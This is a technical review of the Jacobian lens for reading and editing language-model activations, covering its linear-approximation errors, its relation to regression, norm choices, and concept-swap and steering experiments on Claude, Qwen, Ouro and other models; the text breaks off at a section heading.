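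Mistakes in the computation can be hard to notice. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* took several attempts to match a published lens, and every faulty version produced plausible-looking results. One version recorded the state entering each layer instead of the state leaving it. Its matrices therefore belonged to the neighbouring layer, but they still had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the published ones. The end point was another source of error. Both this lens and the one by Nanda's team measure effects on the second-to-last layer's output, whereas *The Jacobian lens* uses the last layer's.

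*J-Lens*, an attempted replication on GPT-2, describes two checks. The first was to replace $J_\ell$ with the identity, which should reproduce the logit lens, and the two outputs were exactly equal. For the second, the author changed the state slightly, ran the real network and compared the measured change with the change calculated from the derivatives. The two differed by less than one part in a million.

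## When does one averaged linear map describe a nonlinear network?

The derivatives in that last check were accurate because the change was tiny and the text stayed the same. The J-lens instead multiplies a whole state from a new text by one matrix averaged over many other texts. This creates three problems. A derivative is reliable only for small changes, the formula drops the constant term, and opposite effects in different contexts cancel in the average.

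### From a small push to a whole state

A derivative can be far off in predicting the effect of a large change. For $f(h) = h^3$, the slope at 0 is 0, so the derivative predicts that changing $h$ has no effect. Increasing $h$ from 0 to 0.1 changes the output by only 0.001, but increasing it from 0 to 2 changes the output by 8.

Language models can behave in a similar way. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated the state at an early layer of six open models towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and measured how far the state at the second-to-last layer moved. Small rotations had little effect, but rotations past a threshold had a strong one. A derivative taken on this plateau therefore underestimates the effect of a large change. The models were also more sensitive to directions for single concepts, such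 as gender or wealth, than to mixtures of two concepts, so the derivative's error probably also depends on the direction.

Derivatives predict a single layer's response well over a modest range. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) finds that the Jacobian's prediction is off by about 5 percent when the change is smaller than a tenth of what a layer adds to the stream. A J-lens for a middle layer has to cover dozens of layers, and it multiplies the whole stream rather than a small change to it.

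*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) tests larger steps by moving a model's state from its value on a clean text towards its value on a corrupted one. The derivative closely predicted the change in the logits a quarter of the way, but the error grew with distance. When the model failed to recover from the corruption, the error was about twice as large as when it recovered at a quarter of the way, and about four times as large at the full distance. The paper attributes this to curvature. But simple curvature would make both errors grow with the square of the distance, which would keep their ratio the same, so the response in the failed cases must bend in a more complicated way.

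In some networks, a derivative describes the whole state. A commenter on *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* gives the example of networks that use only ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, and linear layers without constants. At an input of 3, a ReLU has a slope of 1, and 1 × 3 is the correct output. At −3, the slope and the output are both 0. But an averaged slope can give the wrong output. If both inputs are equally common, the average slope is 0.5, which gives 1.5 instead of 3 for an input of 3.

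The J-lens also omits a constant. Let $\mu$ be the average state and $\bar y$ the average output. A linear approximation around the average gives $\bar y + J(h - \mu)$, while the J-lens uses only $Jh$. The difference, $\bar y - J\mu$, is the same vector for every state. It can therefore favour the same words on every text, but omitting it does not change the predicted difference between two states' outputs.

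### Effects that cancel

For small pushes, the average Jacobian gives the average effect, but it doesn't show how much the effect varies from text to text. It may not resemble the Jacobian of any actual text. Suppose one text's Jacobian multiplies the first number of a state by 4 and the second by 1, and another text's does the reverse. Their average multiplies both numbers by 2.5, so it loses the fourfold difference present in each text's Jacobian. Ostrow and colleagues looked for this in four open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. They computed 768 Jacobians for each model, on texts ranging from Swahili Wikipedia to recipes and contracts, and compared how strongly each matrix stretches the directions it affects most. In their plots, the average Jacobian is visibly separate from the individual ones.

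In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) measured how the average Jacobian shrinks over many layers. One model they tested, Ouro-2.6B, runs the same 48 layers four times. On a scale where the identity matrix has size 1, the Jacobians of single prompts had sizes of about 1.3 to 1.5 near the layer where Wang and Reid measured the effect. The average Jacobian had size 1.24 one layer from there, but only 0.13 to 0.3 more than 48 layers away, because the same change moved the final state in different directions on different prompts.

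Wang and Reid found similar shrinkage in Qwen3.6-27B, a conventional model with 64 layers. At a distance of 39 layers, the lens's top token matched the model's output only 2 percent of the time. The J-lens isn't meant to predict the next token, so this low score is less of a problem than it would be for a tuned lens. On the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", the same matrix still brought out "Italy", which appears nowhere in the text. They conclude that most of the state cancels over such distances, while a few directions with consistent effects survive.

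Ouro shows the opposite pattern. Between its second and third passes, the average Jacobian preserved more of the overall state than Qwen's did, but it lost "Italy", even though the states in both passes represent the word. Ouro's training makes the state at the end of each pass readable by the unembedding. According to Wang and Reid, each pass therefore ends by converting its results to something close to output words, and the next pass converts them back nonlinearly. A lens aimed at the final layer showed punctuation throughout the first three passes, while lenses aimed at the end of each pass showed meaningful words from the second pass on.

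So a J-lens reading can be uninformative because no single linear map connects the two layers, and choosing a nearer target layer may help. However, the comparison of the two models follows only one concept through one riddle, so it shows that overall statistics can mislead but not how often they do.

A network may also avoid some cancellation by storing information in a form that has the same effect in every context. Ostrow and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial sequences in which a key could reverse the meaning of an observation. For one hidden variable, the key reversed the meaning half the time, so the observation's effects would cancel completely for an ideal predictor. The effects cancelled much less in the transformers, perhaps because the models had already combined the observation with the key.

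The directions that survive averaging may account for little of the variance in the state. Ostrow and colleagues construct an example in which the state varies almost entirely along a direction whose effects cancel in the average, and hardly at all along the one direction the lens detects. They connect this to Gurnee and colleagues' finding that the J-space never accounts for more than 10 percent of the variance in a model's activations.

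### Is the average derivative a regression?

The J-lens could still be the best linear summary of what the later layers do overall, even if it describes few individual texts well. Yan and colleagues make this argument. They treat the average final state from a position onwards, $y$, as a function of the state $h$ at that position, and ask which linear rule predicts $y$ with the smallest squared error. The answer is ordinary regression:

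$$W^* = \text{Cov}(y, h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}, \qquad b^* = \mathbb{E}[y] - W^*\mu$$

Here $\text{Cov}(h)$ is the covariance matrix of the state, and $\text{Cov}(y,h)$ is the matrix of covariances between the entries of the output and those of the state. The regression uses no derivatives, so $W^*$ has no obvious connection to the average Jacobian.

Stein's identity provides the link. Take a single number $h$ with a smooth probability density $p$. Its average slope is the integral of $f'(h)\,p(h)$, and integration by parts moves the derivative from $f$ to $p$:

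$$\mathbb{E}[f'(h)] = -\int f(h)\,p'(h)\,dh = -\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[f(h)\,\frac{d}{dh}\log p(h)\right]$$

This holds if $f(h)\,p(h)$ shrinks to zero for very large positive and negative $h$. For a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the derivative of $\log p$ is $-(h-\mu)/\sigma^2$. Substituting it gives

$$\mathbb{E}[f'(h)] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f(h)\,(h-\mu)]}{\sigma^2} = \frac{\text{Cov}(f(h),h)}{\text{Var}(h)}$$

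The right-hand side is the regression slope. The same argument works for vectors, so if the states are Gaussian and $y$ depends only on $h$, the average Jacobian equals $W^*$.

For the cube function $h^3$, the average derivative equals the regression slope when $h$ is Gaussian with mean 0, but the two can differ for other distributions. If the Gaussian has variance $\sigma^2$, the derivative $3h^2$ averages to $3\sigma^2$, and the regression slope is $\mathbb{E}[h^4]/\sigma^2 = 3\sigma^4/\sigma^2 = 3\sigma^2$. If $h$ is instead +1 or −1 with equal probability, the derivative is 3 at both points, so its average is 3. But the regression line goes through (−1, −1) and (1, 1), so its slope is 1.

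A theorem by Yitzhaki, which Kunievsky (2025), in *Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World*, extends to several variables, explains the difference. A regression slope is also an average of derivatives, but with its own weights:

$$w(t) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[h-\mu \mid h>t]\;P(h>t)}{\text{Var}(h)}$$

These weights are largest at the mean and fall towards the edges of the distribution. In the example with +1 and −1, the weight is ½ everywhere between the two points. The regression therefore includes the flat middle of the cube, although $h$ is never there:

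$$\int_{-1}^{1} \tfrac12 \cdot 3t^2\,dt = 1$$

For a Gaussian, the weights are the same as the density, so the two averages agree.

The average derivative is better for estimating the effect of a small intervention on $h$. Raising $h$ from 1 to 1.1 raises its cube by 0.331. The average derivative predicts an increase of 0.3, while the regression slope predicts only 0.1. The regression slope is better for predicting the cube from $h$ itself. It is exact on these two points, whereas multiplying $h = 1$ by the average derivative gives 3 instead of 1. The J-lens uses the average derivative but multiplies it by the whole state, as one would to make a prediction.

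Regression also gives more weight to contexts in which the variable varies more, as Kunievsky shows. Suppose a feature raises a logit by 2 per unit in stories and lowers it by 2 per unit in news reports. The two kinds of text are equally common, and the feature averages zero in both, but its variance is 9 in stories and 1 in news. The average derivative is zero, so the J-lens misses the feature. The regression slope is (9 × 2 − 1 × 2) / 10 = 1.6, because stories get nine times the weight of news.

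Ostrow and colleagues object that real hidden states are far from Gaussian. A few entries are orders of magnitude larger than the rest, like the two that Belrose and colleagues had to remove when they compared layers in Pythia 12B. Yan and colleagues account for this with an exact formula for the gap between $W^*$ and the average Jacobian in terms of how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian. The gap is zero if the distribution is Gaussian or the later layers are linear. Neither condition holds exactly in a language model, so the size of the gap matters.

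### Checking the error formula

Yan and colleagues estimate the total squared error of the J-lens by adding two terms:

$$\varepsilon^2 = \varepsilon_{\text{lin}}^2 + \|W^* - J\|^2$$

The first is the squared error that remains even with the best linear rule, because no linear rule can follow a curve. The second is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two matrices. The same mistake in a slope causes larger errors when the states vary more, but the formula doesn't account for this.

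For the cube, if $h$ is +2 or −2 with equal probability, the outputs are +8 and −8, and a regression slope of 4 predicts them perfectly. The average derivative is 12, which predicts +24 and −24. Both predictions are off by 16, so the squared error is 256. The formula gives (4 − 12)² = 64, which has to be multiplied by the variance of $h$, 4, to get the correct 256.

For vectors, the variance becomes the covariance matrix $\Sigma = \text{Cov}(h)$, and the squared error of the J-lens is

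$$\mathbb{E}\|y - Jh\|^2 = \varepsilon_{\text{lin}}^2 + \text{tr}\!\left[(W^*-J)\,\Sigma\,(W^*-J)^\top\right] + \|\mathbb{E}[y] - J\mu\|^2$$

The trace, written tr, sums the errors over all output entries, and the last term comes from the missing constant. The weighting by $\Sigma$ could matter a lot in models where a few entries have very large variance, because a small slope error in those entries can outweigh large errors in the others.

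In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that both of their terms and the error they measured shrank as the lens's layer got closer to the final layer. They count this as support for their theory, but it is weak evidence for their particular formula. At later layers, the linear map has less computation to approximate, so almost any measure of error would shrink.

A more serious problem for the theory is that final states also depend on other positions. Suppose the later output equals a number $c$ at another position, and $h$ and $c$ each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The derivative of the output with respect to $h$ is 0, but regressing the output on $h$ gives a slope of 0.8, even when every variable is Gaussian and every relationship is linear. The regression would have to include $c$ as well to recover the derivative.

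So Gaussian states alone would not make the J-lens the kind of regression Yan and colleagues describe. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* prefers Jacobians to regression but calls the average Jacobian a crude approach that will miss some concepts and produce false positives.

Fitting the lens on more text reduces sampling noise but not the error due to curvature. *Anthropic's J-Lens* reports that in GPT-2-medium, sampling noise was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes four times as many prompts. The noise was also about four times as large at layer 4 as at layer 20, so an equally precise matrix for layer 4 would need about sixteen times as many prompts.

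### Do a few positions matter most?

A minority of position pairs accounts for most of the Jacobian's total squared size, so Yan and colleagues suspected that the others mainly add noise. They rebuilt the Qwen3-8B lens using only the pairs with the largest Jacobians and tested it on six tasks, including multi-step questions, multilingual prompts and poetry.

A lens produces a list of words at every layer and position of a prompt. For each prompt, the researchers listed the intermediate concepts that the model should need. Their main score counts the combinations of layer and position where one of these concepts appears among the top ten words, although they call it the intermediate-concept recall rate. A second score counts how many layers in a row, going back from the last, have the true next token at the top. The table shows both scores, averaged over the six tasks.

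| Position pairs used | Concept cells | Next-token layers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18.71 | 0.94 |
| Largest 50% | 18.60 | 0.98 |
| Largest 20% | 22.14 | 1.00 |
| Largest 10% | 22.00 | 1.00 |
| Largest 1% | 16.45 | 0.98 |
| All except same-position pairs | 15.02 | 0.63 |
| Same-position pairs only | 17.07 | 1.00 |

Keeping the largest 20 percent raised the concept score by 18 percent. Multilingual prompts rose from 40.07 to 48.40 and accounted for about two fifths of the gain, while multi-step questions fell slightly, from 16.58 to 16.35. Longer prompts can score higher just because they have more cells. The score also doesn't penalize showing a concept where the model isn't using it, so a lens that showed the right words indiscriminately would score well. Yan and colleagues tested one model and describe the work as still in progress.

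Filtering also changes what the lens estimates. The original average estimates the expected effect of an intervention at a randomly chosen pair of positions, while the filtered average estimates the effect at pairs where it is unusually large. The filtered average may therefore be better for finding concepts but worse for predicting what a typical intervention will do.

The last two rows of the table come from an attempt to separate immediate predictions from longer-lasting concepts. Removing the same-position pairs, which describe a state's effect on the next token, lowered both scores, although Yan and colleagues had expected it to leave mainly concepts. Using only the same-position pairs, a few percent of the total, kept 91 percent of the original concept score.

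This is hard to reconcile with Nanda's report that, in Anthropic's tests, effects on later positions accounted for most of the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens. Part of the explanation may be that Yan and colleagues count cells at every layer, and many intermediate concepts are probably still present in late layers, where even simple lenses can read them. Yan and colleagues didn't test the logit lens, so we can't tell how many of the 17.07 cells it would have found. The two groups also used different models and scores.

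### How large is an effect?

Ranking position pairs by the size of their Jacobians requires a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. Yan and colleagues use the most common one, which squares the change in each entry of the final state and adds up the results. But the model's last normalization multiplies each entry by a learned factor before the unembedding. If one entry has a factor of 1/30 and another a factor of 1, a change of 30 in the first becomes as large as a change of 1 in the second. Because the usual norm is applied before this step, it measures the first change as 30 times larger.

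Google's Gemma-4-31B has factors this uneven. In an unfinished exploration of the model, a researcher looked for the directions at each layer with the largest average effects on the final state. Measured by the usual norm, a few directions accounted for nearly all of the effect, but steering along them did very little. They no longer seemed important once the researcher included the learned factors, and leaving out just eight entries of the final state gave roughly the same result.

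The J-lens's word lists don't have this problem, because the readout formula applies the normalization before the unembedding. But the J-lens vectors can have it if one computes them from the raw unembedding rows. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) avoids this by multiplying the learned factors into the unembedding first.

A few strong directions can also distort the lens's readings. In GPT-2-medium, *Anthropic's J-Lens* found that the Jacobian amplified some directions about ten times as much as the residual connection did, which gave too much weight to grammar and punctuation. The uncorrected J-lens agreed with the model's next token less often than the logit lens did. Adding a multiple of the identity to the Jacobian fixed this, and at layer 12 the corrected lens scored slightly higher than the logit lens (0.294 against 0.275). Some of the recovery was inevitable,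 since a large enough multiple turns the J-lens into the logit lens.

Measuring changes in the logits instead of the final state doesn't fully solve the problem either. Adding 1 to all 50,257 of GPT-2's logits moves the logit vector a distance of 224 but leaves every probability the same. In the early layers of Gemma-4-31B, the directions with the largest effects on the logits mostly made tiny changes to the logits of a huge number of tokens, many of which rarely occur in text. These directions also made the early layers look much more alike than they did under other norms.

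The researcher therefore switched to a norm based on KL divergence, which gives more weight to tokens to which the model assigns high probability. With this norm, the strongest direction at layer 30 had British spellings and words like "splendid" at one end and business vocabulary like "leveraging" at the other. When the model continued a passage about an English village, steering one way along this direction gave the village a manor that belonged to the lords of a castle, and steering the other way gave it new homes and businesses.

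## Do interventions confirm what the Jacobian lens reads?

If the J-lens shows "spider" at a middle layer, strengthening, weakening or replacing that part of the state should change the model's later output. An experimenter can test this prediction by making one of these changes to the state.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude, its language model, to think of a sport silently and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was at the top of the J-lens list, and Claude answered "soccer". But the lens could have been reading a representation that tracked Claude's choice without affecting it. The researchers therefore replaced the "Soccer" vector in the state with an equally strong "Rugby" vector, and Claude reported that it had been thinking of rugby.

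This result shows that what the lens reads affects the model's output. But the "Rugby" vector is by definition the direction that makes the model more likely to say "rugby", so it is unsurprising that editing it changes a one-word answer. Editing a concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer is a more informative test.

### Adding, removing and swapping

Besides adding a word's J-lens vector to the state, researchers can remove it. They scale the vector to length 1, call the result $d$, and subtract the state's component along it:

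$$\tilde h = h - (h \cdot d)\,d$$

A swap involves two words, $a$ and $b$. It first splits the state into a multiple of each word's vector and a remainder $r$ at right angles to both, and then exchanges the two multiples:

$$h = c_a v_a + c_b v_b + r \quad\longrightarrow\quad \tilde h = c_b v_a + c_a v_b + r$$

Suppose the vector for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the vector for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the state is (3, 0, 5). The state then contains 3 units of "spider", no "ant", and a remainder of (0, 0, 5). After the swap, it contains 3 units of "ant", no "spider", and the same remainder, so the new state is (1.8, 2.4, 5). Keeping the remainder preserves whatever else the state encodes.

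The two vectors in this example overlap, as the vectors of related words usually do. In Ouro-2.6B, which runs its layers four times, Wang and Reid measured an average cosine similarity of 0.67 between the vectors of different months and 0.36 between those of different countries. Removing one month's vector therefore also removes part of the other months' vectors.

Researchers usually edit a whole band of layers, because later layers can recompute the original concept from the rest of the text. Wang and Reid observed this in Ouro. When they swapped a concept only during the second of the four passes, the answer changed in 21 percent of trials, compared with 38 percent when they continued the swap to the end. In the failed trials, the new answer rose to a median rank of 7 by the end of the second pass but fell back to 44 by the end of the fourth, and the original answer returned to first place.

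### Changing a step in the reasoning

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal and then recall how many legs it has. The Jacobian lens showed "spider" partway through Claude's layers. When the Anthropic researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8.

The lens's linear estimate predicts that the swap will make Claude more likely to say "ant" and less likely to say "spider", but it doesn't predict the answer 6. Claude answers 6 because later layers look up the number of legs for whichever animal the state represents. The result therefore supports the claim that the direction that gets Claude to say "ant" is close to the direction it uses to represent an ant while working out something else, which is a stronger claim than the lens formula makes.

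In another experiment, the researchers made the same edit to Claude's processing of four prompts about France, using J-lens vectors to swap "France" for "China". Claude's answers changed to Beijing for the capital, Chinese for the language, Asia for the continent and yuan for the currency. Anthropic argues that all four questions must draw on one shared representation of the country, since with four separate copies a single edit could have changed only one answer. This argument has a gap, because a J-lens vector is an average over many contexts. If there were four copies in four directions, the vector could overlap with all of them, and one edit could change all four answers.

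Swaps can also change a plan. When Claude begins a line that completes a rhyme in a couplet, the J-lens already shows the rhyme word, and swapping that word changes the whole line. Neel Nanda, in the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, mentions a poem that ended with either "the coming fight" or "the morning light", depending on the swap. The word before the rhyme changed too, as one would expect if the model chooses earlier words to suit a later one.

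These swaps succeeded, but many fail. According to Wang and Reid, the success rate in the original study was 40 percent when one concept had to work for several kinds of question, and between 54 and 70 percent on two-step questions. In tests like the one with the sport, where a swap counted as successful if the new word was among the model's top five words, the rate was between 59 and 88 percent.

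### Readable but not used

The researchers also gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. Asked which language the passage was in, Claude answered French. Asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Dehaene and Naccache add that it gave "Bonjour" for "hello" and the franc as the country's currency before the euro. But when Claude only had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

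So a readout can accurately show what the state contains without explaining a particular output. The swap suggests that the representation the J-lens reads as "Spanish" doesn't cause the Spanish in the text, because Claude doesn't seem to need it to continue the text. Whether a model uses a piece of information depends on the task, so one has to test each task separately.

Anthropic concludes that the model uses the J-space to name the language, but continues the passage automatically. Alternatively, the swap could be strong enough to change the named language but too weak to change the continuation, because it leaves the words of the passage in place and every one of them is evidence that the next word should be Spanish. Increasing the strength of the swap until the continuation changes or the text becomes incoherent would help distinguish the two explanations.

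The J-lens's matrix is an average over other texts, so a concept that would usually affect the output can show up in a reading even if it has no effect in the current text. "Spanish" seems to have been such a concept in Claude. This is a problem for Wang and Reid's argument that the lens can't detect information that isn't influencing the next token because it is built from influences on the output. In Qwen3.6-27B, by contrast, they found the passage's language among the top words whenever the task made it relevant, and never when it didn't.

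### The workspace interpretation

The Anthropic researchers based their interpretation of these results on global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. In this theory, many specialized brain processes work separately and unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when it enters a small channel that they can all use. Anthropic thinks the J-space plays a similar role in Claude.

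The swaps are part of the evidence, since one edit to "France" affected several kinds of answer. When the researchers also removed the most active J-space contents at every point in the text, Claude still wrote fluently, classified sentiment and found facts in a passage about as well as before. But its performance on multi-step reasoning dropped to nearly zero, and it became worse at summaries and rhyming poems than a much smaller model. In some parts of the network, about a hundred times as many components were connected to J-space directions as to ordinary ones.

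Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the brain version of the theory, see close parallels but also differences. One difference is that the brain keeps information in its workspace through loops of activity, while a transformer runs through its layers once per token. Anthropic says its experiments don't show whether Claude can have experiences. Nanda declines to judge the comparison with the brain, but he is convinced that models have a working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives a rough view of it.

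### Does the new vector already contain the answer?

When replacing the "France" vector with the "China" vector changes the answer from Paris to Beijing, the model may have looked up the capital of China. But the "China" vector may also make "Beijing" more likely directly, in which case the experiment would have edited the answer rather than an intermediate step.

Nanda considers two versions of this objection, using the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". In the first, the vector for "Paris" is roughly the vector for "France" plus a direction that means "is a capital city". The model could then detect in parallel that the topic is French and that the answer should be a capital, and add the corresponding vectors without first identifying the country. In the second, the vectors for "France" and "Paris" happen to be similar, so changing one partly changes the other.

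If either version were right, swapping the answer should work about as well as swapping the intermediate concept. But in the layers where Claude had probably identified the country but not yet found the capital, swapping the country was much more effective. Nanda therefore considers both versions unlikely for Claude. He finds some other cases even harder to explain this way. In multi-step arithmetic, edits to the intermediate results worked in separate bands of layers, in the order in which a person would compute the results. The same bands appeared with vectors that the researchers had obtained without the J-lens, by comparing average activations.

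Nanda's own replication gave less clear results. His team fitted a J-lens on Qwen 3.6 27B and measured how much each swap raised the probability of the new correct answer. On two-step factual questions, swapping the intermediate concept had a weak effect in the right direction, but swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and included too many pairs like France and Paris. Even if he is right, this part of the replication doesn't rule out the simpler explanation for Qwen.

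Other parts gave mixed results:

- Swaps worked on multilingual prompts, and the readouts did too.
- In tests like the one with the sport, swaps had a weak but positive effect.
- Asking the model to think about one thing while writing another had moderate success.
- The experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, which Nanda thinks could be due to experimenter error or to a weaker model.

Wang and Reid reran eleven kinds of experiment on the same model, with a lens fitted on 1,000 prompts instead of 25. Swaps across layers 24 to 48 changed answers at rates close to the original figures: 42 percent in the test with several kinds of question, 52 percent on two-step questions and 69 percent in the naming test. The 52 percent is high, given that the model got only 63 percent of the two-step questions right without any intervention. But we can't tell from success rates alone whether the intermediate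 vector also carried the answer.

One of the original results did not replicate on Qwen. The Anthropic researchers told Claude that someone might have injected a thought into its activations, and after they added the "lightning" vector, Claude reported lightning. When Wang and Reid tried the experiment on Qwen, no injected concept ranked higher than 173rd among the words the model might have said.

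He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, describe a test that separates passing on an answer from computing one. They used small models with two modules. One knows who holds each object, and the other knows where each person is. Suppose that Bill is in the hospital and that Jeff, who has the football, is in the room. In a second story, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. He and Wu run the model on the first story, ask where the football is, and replace the message between the modules with the one from the second story. There are three possible answers:

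- "Room" means that the receiving module ignored the new message.
- "Kitchen" means that the message contained a finished answer, which the module passed on.
- "Hospital" means that the message contained "Bill", whom the module looked up in its own memory.

He and Wu tried the test on models they had built to work in one way or the other, and it was right in every case. They then applied it to four language models of 6.9 million parameters, in which modules can communicate only through a shared channel. With the replacement, the answer was the equivalent of "hospital" in 97 percent of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4 percent without it. An ordinary swap gave the same result for two further models that differed only in their training data, but the three-answer test showed that one passed on finished answers and the other looked them up.

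He and Wu did not test the J-space, but one could adapt their design to do so by inventing facts. In a story, people in France might pay with beads and people in China with shells. After a swap from "France" to "China", the answer "beads" would mean that the swap had failed. "Yuan" would mean that the vector itself contained the answer, and "shells" would mean that the model had looked up the new country in the story.

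### Why writing needs a better vector than reading

A J-lens vector only approximates the direction in which a model represents a concept. Nanda warns that this error matters more for interventions than for readings. Suppose a model represents a concept along (1, 0), but the lens gives the vector (0.8, 0.6), which also has length 1. If the state is (10, 0), the lens gives the concept a score of 8 instead of 10, but the word probably still appears near the top of the list.

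Removing the concept works much less well. Subtracting the component along the lens vector leaves (3.6, −4.8), so more than a third of the concept remains, and the second number, which is unrelated to the concept, has changed by 4.8. Removing the concept completely requires subtracting 12.5 times the lens vector, which leaves (0, −7.5) and changes the second number even more.

Removing J-lens vectors seems to be a weak intervention in Qwen3.6-27B. When Wang and Reid removed the vector for the concept a question was about, 72 percent of the previously correct answers stayed correct. Removing an unrelated word's vector never changed an answer, so the effect was specific to the concept. When they removed the ten most important vectors at every position, 64 percent of answers stayed correct, compared with 97 percent when they removed the vectors for ten random words.

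A failed removal may also mean that the model can reach the answer another way. In Ouro, removing one concept's vector during the second pass changed none of 42 answers, but removing ten vectors during the same pass left only 6 of the 42 correct. From the first test alone, Wang and Reid might have concluded that the model didn't use the J-space during that pass.

Researchers disagree about how useful the J-lens vectors are for interventions. Barez and colleagues consider usefulness for interventions an advantage of the J-lens over the logit lens and the tuned lens, which they regard mainly as tools for reading. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), which studies the 7-billion-parameter model Minerva, finds the J-lens more useful for reading than for intervening. In its intervention test of 25 prompts, most of them built around a false assumption, erasing the direction of the falsehood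 made 3 answers worse. Because the test used so few prompts and only one model, this result is at most a reason for caution.

### Words about the computation itself

Most of the words in these experiments name something the model is representing, such as a country or an animal. Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia found some, which they call meta-tokens, that seem to describe what the model is doing. Qwen's vocabulary has many Chinese tokens that each encode a whole phrase. Four of them, with meanings such as "what does this mean" and "this sentence", kept appearing when the text was ambiguous. After "the drummer boy marched in line," and a line break, these tokens appeared shortly before "song" or "poem".

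To test whether what the lens reads affects the model's responses, the team subtracted the corresponding J-lens vectors while the model read six prompts that contained a pun, a rhyme or a request for wordplay. They generated 50 responses per prompt at the highest steering strength that kept the text coherent, and another language model judged whether each response recognized the pun, rhyme or request. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the unedited model explained the pun, while the steered model praised the egg's nutritional value. Subtracting these vectors reduced recognition more than subtracting random ones.

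The team had picked the six prompts because the meta-tokens were prominent in them, and Nanda calls the results preliminary. Steering at a single position had no effect, and simply removing the vectors was largely ineffective. The weak effect of removal is consistent with the vectors being only roughly right. Removal would then leave part of the signal behind, and subtracting more than the measured component can make up for that.

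In later experiments, the team found an informative readout whose J-lens vector had no effect when they intervened with it. When Qwen had to find the lowest common multiple of two numbers, "gcd" (greatest common divisor) appeared in the middle layers. One way to find the lowest common multiple is to multiply the two numbers and divide by their greatest common divisor. The team then built other vectors from the model's average states on problems whose greatest common divisor was, say, 9 or 3. For 27 and 90, the product is 2,430, and dividing by 9 gives the right answer, 270. Replacing the vector for 9 with the vector for 3 made the model answer 810, which is 2,430 divided by 3.

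The word "gcd" therefore corresponded to a quantity that the model used, even though the J-lens vector for "gcd" could not be used to change that quantity. When an intervention with a J-lens vector fails, the failure is only weak evidence that the readout is wrong.

### How far does the derivative reach?

The J-lens estimates the effect of a tiny change to the model's state, whereas swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the state enough for later layers to retrieve a different fact. The derivative isn't guaranteed to be accurate for a change that large, so only experiments can show how well the vectors work for swaps.

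*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* tests J-lens vectors with very large pushes. In 23 language models, the researchers took the J-lens vector of an object's name, scaled it to the state's typical distance from its average, and added it at all but the first 16 positions of a text. On average, this raised the name's logit by 15.7 more than the logits of the other names. The vectors therefore work in the intended direction even with pushes this large, but the result doesn't show that the derivative correctly predicts the size of the effect.

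Making a model say "elephant" also doesn't show that it will reason about elephants. The researchers came closer to testing this with Qwen3-VL, which takes images as well as text. They took J-lens vectors from other language models and rotated them into Qwen3-VL's coordinates. They then added the difference between two of these vectors, such as "elephant" minus "dog", to the vectors that represent a photo, and asked the model about the object's visible features without naming the object. The answers fitted the new object on 74 percent of the questions, compared with 6 percent without the edit.

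Komanduri and colleagues measure how strongly a model must be steered before its answer changes, and expect wrong answers to change with less steering. For each question, they find the word that most often tops the J-lens list in the last ten layers. They then add or subtract its vector at the last token of the prompt, raising the strength from 1 to 50 percent of the state's length in steps of 1 percent. The causal robustness margin is the smallest strength that changes the meaning of the answer.

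Correct answers had larger average margins than wrong ones in every case across five sets of questions and three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. For Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions, the average margin was 15 percent of the state's length for correct answers and 5 percent for wrong ones. But the two groups overlap a lot. In a random pair of one correct and one wrong answer, the wrong one has the smaller margin 56 to 75 percent of the time, depending on the model and the questions, compared with 50 percent by chance.

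Measures that take less compute often do better than the margin on their own. On the same trivia questions, the margin scored 74 percent for Llama, while the average uncertainty of its next-token predictions scored 83 percent. Combining the margin with other measures usually helped. For Gemma-3-12B, adding the margin to a method that compares ten sampled answers raised that method's score from 65 to 75 percent. On medical exam questions, however, adding the margin to the model's highest token probability slightly lowered the score for all three models.

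Komanduri and colleagues also trained the models on facts about certain people and things, which should make the models' answers about them more robust. As a control, they asked about people and things that were not in the training.

| Model | Correct answers on trained facts | Change in margin, trained | Change in margin, control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.1% → 55.4% | +0.018 | −0.006 |
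| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.0% → 32.8% | +0.018 | +0.016 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 6.1% → 43.0% | +0.007 | −0.002 |

The results for Llama and Gemma match the expectation. In Qwen, the margin grew almost as much for facts that the training didn't cover, so most of the increase there must have another cause.

It is also unclear how much the margin depends on the concept behind the vector. So close to the output, a J-lens vector mostly moves the logits directly, and a small push in any of many directions will change an answer that is only slightly ahead of the alternatives. Repeating the search with random vectors of the same length would show whether the J-lens direction has more effect than a random one.

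## Which lens reads better, and by what test?

Gemma-3-4B correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The token after "Dallas" is "is", and the one after that is "Austin". The word "Texas", which the model needs to get from Dallas to Austin, never appears in the text. A lens could sensibly show any of these three words at "Dallas", but only one can rank first, so a comparison of lenses depends on which word the tester counts as correct.

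### The replication on GPT-2

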